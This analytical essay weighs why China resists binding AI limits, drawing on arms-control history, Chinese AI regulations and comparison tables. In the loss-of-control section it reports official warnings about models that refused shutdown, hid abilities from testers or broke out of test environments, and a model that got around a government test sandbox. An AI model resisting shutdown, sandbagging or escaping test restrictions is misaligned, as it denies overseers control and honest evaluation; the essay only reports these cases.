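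Chinese military writing is also suspicious of arms control. The description of arms control as a "struggle", which McGuire cites, comes from the army's *Science of Military Strategy* (2013). Hiim and Trøan (2021) trace Chinese strategists' views over a decade in *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control*. Many strategists saw American invitations to nuclear talks as a trap to lock in American superiority and win the moral high ground. They also feared that greater openness would weaken China's deterrent.

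Much of this distrust comes from being behind, because nobody can lock a country into inferiority once it has caught up. Hiim and Trøan themselves think China is unlikely to accept a cap on its nuclear arsenal unless the cap is very high, as the weak form of the parity hypothesis predicts.

The army believes that arms concessions helped to weaken the Soviet Union. This is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because Moscow made its largest concessions in the late 1980s, long after it had caught up in missiles. Anyone who draws that lesson would still be wary of arms control at parity.

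Distrust also explains why China was slow to accept a promise that required almost nothing of it. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), Biden's former national security adviser writes that the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, and describes the Chinese as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. He adds that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so by agreeing Beijing also risked differing publicly with Moscow. If China resisted only limits that slowed its catch-up, it should have agreed much sooner.

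At least twice, China has accepted foreign inspectors or an American proposal where it had little to lose, though it would be expected to resist both if distrust were the main cause. It lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, and in September 2026 it accepted the American idea of an incident channel within five days.

Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks distrust can be reduced. In lecture slides, he attributes it to a "lack of nuanced understandings" between countries. He recommends introducing Chinese experts to American domestic debates and holding joint exercises on shared dangers, including the use of AI in nuclear systems. In *View From Beijing* (2020), he also expects nuclear arms control with China to require confidence-building measures. If he is right, a few years of such contacts could make Beijing more willing to accept limits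 even if the gap stayed the same.

### Standing among developing countries

China may also avoid limits on AI because the countries it wants to lead are not asking for them. Most developing countries want access to AI, training and a say in the rules. Beijing gains support by offering these things and would gain little support by proposing a cap on training compute. China would have the same incentive if it were ahead in AI.

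China's choice of venues fits this account. China used the UN meetings of September 2025 to launch an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the initiative as a relatively vague call for other countries to follow China's example in spreading AI through the economy.

If this account is right, China will accept a limit once most developing countries support it. It has not done so consistently. It stayed out of the Seoul plan for risk thresholds, which several large developing countries joined. It also abstained on the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which 118 countries supported.

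China's wish for standing may still explain why it abstained when the United States and Russia voted no. According to Hiim and Trøan, Chinese strategists have long worried that isolation in disarmament talks could harm the country's image. The wish for standing therefore seems to affect how and where China declines a limit more than whether it declines.

### Relief from chip controls

McGuire thinks China uses safety talks to seek technology. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, instead blames Washington, arguing that American chip controls have blocked an international safety regime because no rules can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. On either view, chips are central to what China will agree to.

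A Chinese official who complained about chips at a safety meeting could also claim that they are a safety issue. TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, warns in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that "certain countries" are using technological monopolies and export controls to cut the global supply chain. The framework, a set of official guidelines that first appeared in 2024, now lists this risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities.

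This explanation overlaps with the parity hypothesis, because a country with equally good chips would not need relief. The two differ on how China would respond if Washington offered chips in exchange for a real limit. If China mainly wants chips, it might accept. Under the weak form of the hypothesis, it would refuse any limit that left it behind, unless the chips let it catch up despite the limit.

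If chips were China's main reason for talking, its interest should fall when Washington rules out relief from chip restrictions. So far its interest has not fallen, either in the September talks or after the new American chip rule in November.

Even the Geneva talks may have involved more than chips. Sullivan writes that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. His account is much more favorable than McGuire's, although both men worked for Biden. Sullivan is arguing for more talks and McGuire for tighter controls, so each has a reason to describe the meeting as he does.

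### What China imposes on its own developers

If Chinese leaders are worried about advanced AI, they should be willing to burden Chinese developers without waiting for a deal with Washington. Beijing has issued many AI rules since 2023, but few affect the training of frontier models.

| Measure | Main requirements | Legal force | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Public services must follow content rules, and many must register | Binding | Small, since the rules exempt models not offered to the public |
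| Labelling rules, September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content | Binding | None |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, January 2026 | The state must support AI and strengthen ethics and oversight | Binding, but without detailed duties | None yet |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Committees must review AI projects before they proceed | Binding | Possible delays |
| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Guidelines | Small |
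| AI companion rules, July 2026 | Protections for users, and no virtual partners for minors | Binding | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Tests, human control and emergency stops | Voluntary | None unless regulators adopt it |

The exemption in the 2023 rules matters most because it lets a company train a model as large as its chips allow and meet the content requirements only when it releases the model to the Chinese public. Filtering training data adds some work, but no rule in the table limits training compute or requires a developer to stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

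Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Privacy, discrimination and effects on workers have played a smaller part. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by "AI safety". An American and a Chinese negotiator could therefore agree that AI must be safe while worrying about different things.

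The ethics measures come closest to slowing frontier research. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, they apply to companies as well as universities, and some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The final version also dropped a phrase that would have required committees only "where conditions permit". But a company can review its own projects, and the supporting standards were still to come. If a committee delayed a frontier model, the measures would rate as "some effect" on the scale used for China's international commitments.

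China has loosened other rules. The draft companion rules required a human to take over in emergencies, such as a user considering suicide. The final version instead requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

China still has no general AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on one (Caixin, 2026). Wang also promised transition periods to ease the burden on companies, and "sandboxes" where they can experiment under supervision (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026). Developers would have to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Three days later, Xinhua reported that the legislature had passed laws on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic environment, but none on AI.

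### Whether Beijing fears losing control

The voluntary framework is the best evidence that officials take extreme risks seriously. According to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version, from September 2024, raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the danger of a sudden leap in intelligence. Its remedies included "circuit breakers" for extreme situations and keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training.

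In the third version, TC260 warns that AI is starting to improve itself in ways that people could be unable to predict or control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments. TC260 also wants to develop shared principles for catastrophic risks, though it still makes innovation the "first priority".

These warnings could lead to binding rules. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the third version a benchmark that regulators may follow. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. But the standards that had taken effect when they wrote covered the labelling of AI-generated content, not loss of control. Similarly, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators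 target large model risks* (2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark, announced in July 2026, that deals with concerns such as data leaks and false answers.

Fear of AI can also make a country less willing to accept limits, because it wants stronger models for its own defence. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's infrastructure.

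Beijing would show concern more clearly by holding back a Chinese model. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times. There is no public record of Beijing requiring Moonshot to withdraw or retrain the model in response. China could be waiting for the United States to accept the same burden, but that would mean its concern is not strong enough to make it act alone.

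### The scientists who want limits

Chinese scientists have gone further in statements with Western colleagues. Besides the 2024 proposal in Beijing to forbid AI from copying or improving itself without human approval, three later texts stand out:

- In a paper in *Science* in May 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in saying that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared.
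- At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao, Hinton and others called for red lines that countries could verify.
- In October 2025 Yao and Zhang signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, and strong public support.

These scientists were willing to accept a halt or a ban while China was behind, even though either could stop it from catching up. Their government has not endorsed any of the three texts.

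Some of the signatories are close to policymakers. Xue has led a government expert committee on AI governance, and Xi wrote personally to Yao in 2024.

Their ideas seem to reach official documents. The first framework warned about self-replication six months after the Beijing meeting, although officials could have picked up the idea elsewhere. Experts from research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped with the second version. The cyberspace regulator then published a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily.

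But these experts cannot make the government act. Yaqiu Wang argues that they can give advice within political constraints but cannot put independent pressure on the government. Their signatures are good evidence that influential people in China want limits on AI, but weak evidence that Xi would accept one.

### Fields where China is not behind

If China refuses limits because it is behind, it should be more willing to accept them where it is level or ahead. Ground-launched missiles are a good test. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and built a large force of them. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty.

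When the Trump administration was leaving the treaty in 2018 and 2019, it raised the idea of a wider agreement that included China, but Beijing refused. According to Hiim and Trøan, Chinese officials thought the United States really wanted the freedom to deploy new missiles in Europe and Asia. Whatever Washington's motive, China was far ahead in these missiles, and joining would have meant giving up most of its force.

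Defenders of the parity hypothesis can reply that China needed these missiles to make up for weaker ships, aircraft and nuclear forces. That is plausible, but it turns the hypothesis into a claim about overall military strength, as in the Soviet case. China could then catch up in AI and still refuse a limit because it was behind in another area of military strength.

A simpler explanation is that countries refuse limits that would hurt them more than their rivals. A freeze would hurt the trailing state more, while a ban on a weapon hurts whichever state has the most of it. This also explains why Washington resists limits on AI while the United States is ahead.

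China's lead in open-weight models provides weaker evidence, because nobody has offered it a limit on releasing them. But China has been slow to restrict their release itself. Sheehan and Singer call the framework's 2025 discussion of open-weight risks the first authoritative one in China, but its only proposed remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng said China would continue to encourage open development. By then, Chinese models had accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open models over a one-year period, compared with 15.8% for American ones.

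China accepts binding limits in some fields where it leads. It is the world's largest producer of hydrofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the Kigali Amendment, which it joined in 2021, it had to freeze its production and use of them from 2024 and must cut both by 80% by 2045. Rich countries had to start earlier. These gases have little to do with military rivalry, so China seems to distrust arms control with the United States more than treaties in general.

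### Whether China became more willing as the gap narrowed

In AI, China's engagement has not followed the gap closely. The two governments held no AI talks in early 2025, when the gap was at its narrowest, and agreed to resume them in May 2026, after it had widened. Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel required China to slow down, so both measure its willingness to talk rather than to accept a limit.

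The domestic warnings don't follow the gap either. TC260 strengthened its language on loss of control in September 2025, in a year when China fell further behind, and again in 2026, when Chinese models were catching up. This suggests that officials were reacting to how powerful AI had become, whichever country was ahead.

The nuclear gap has narrowed more steadily. In 2021 Hiim and Trøan put China's stockpile in the "low 200s" and the American one at about 3,800, a ratio of at least 16 to one. By January 2025 the ratio was about six to one. China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 and joined a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks in 2026, but it has not accepted a cap on its arsenal.

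China made its clearest sacrifice in 1996, when it signed the nuclear test ban. It was much further behind then than it is now, yet it has not since accepted another nuclear limit as significant. A defender of the hypothesis could say that willingness to accept limits rises only close to parity, which China has not reached in nuclear weapons, but then the nuclear record would not test the hypothesis.

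### Evidence that separates the explanations

The table compares the five explanations. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction. "Being behind" refers to the weak form of the parity hypothesis.

| Observation | Being behind | Distrust | Standing | Chip relief | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China signs declarations that contain no thresholds | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
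| It calls for rules led by the United Nations | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| It takes over a year to agree to the Lima sentence | Does not fit | Fits | — | — | Does not fit |
| It accepts an incident channel without relief on chips | Fits | Does not fit | — | Does not fit | Fits |
| It refuses missile limits where it is ahead | Does not fit | Fits | — | — | — |
| It signs the test ban when far behind | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | — | — |
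| It places few burdens on frontier training at home | Fits | — | — | — | Does not fit |

The first two rows cannot settle arguments about China's motives, though they are the evidence cited most often. If China had a 90% chance of signing a harmless declaration under every explanation, its signature would leave each explanation as likely as before. The missile refusal is more useful. If it had a 70% chance under distrust and a 20% chance under the parity hypothesis, it would multiply the odds of distrust over the hypothesis by 3.5. These numbers are invented, and defenders of the hypothesis would choose a figure higher than 20%.

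No single explanation fits every row. Distrust best explains the refusals, but it explains the incident channel and the test ban less well. Being behind explains why China protects its developers at home, but so would a wish for economic growth, which would continue even if China reached parity. The causes can also work together, since a government that distrusts American motives will see more danger in being behind.

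A better test would be to offer China the same limit from two sources. Washington could propose a common ceiling on training compute, high enough not to slow China's efforts to catch up, and a group of developing countries could propose an identical ceiling with the same inspectors. If China rejected the American proposal but accepted the other, the cause would be distrust or a wish for standing, because its position in the race would be the same in both cases.
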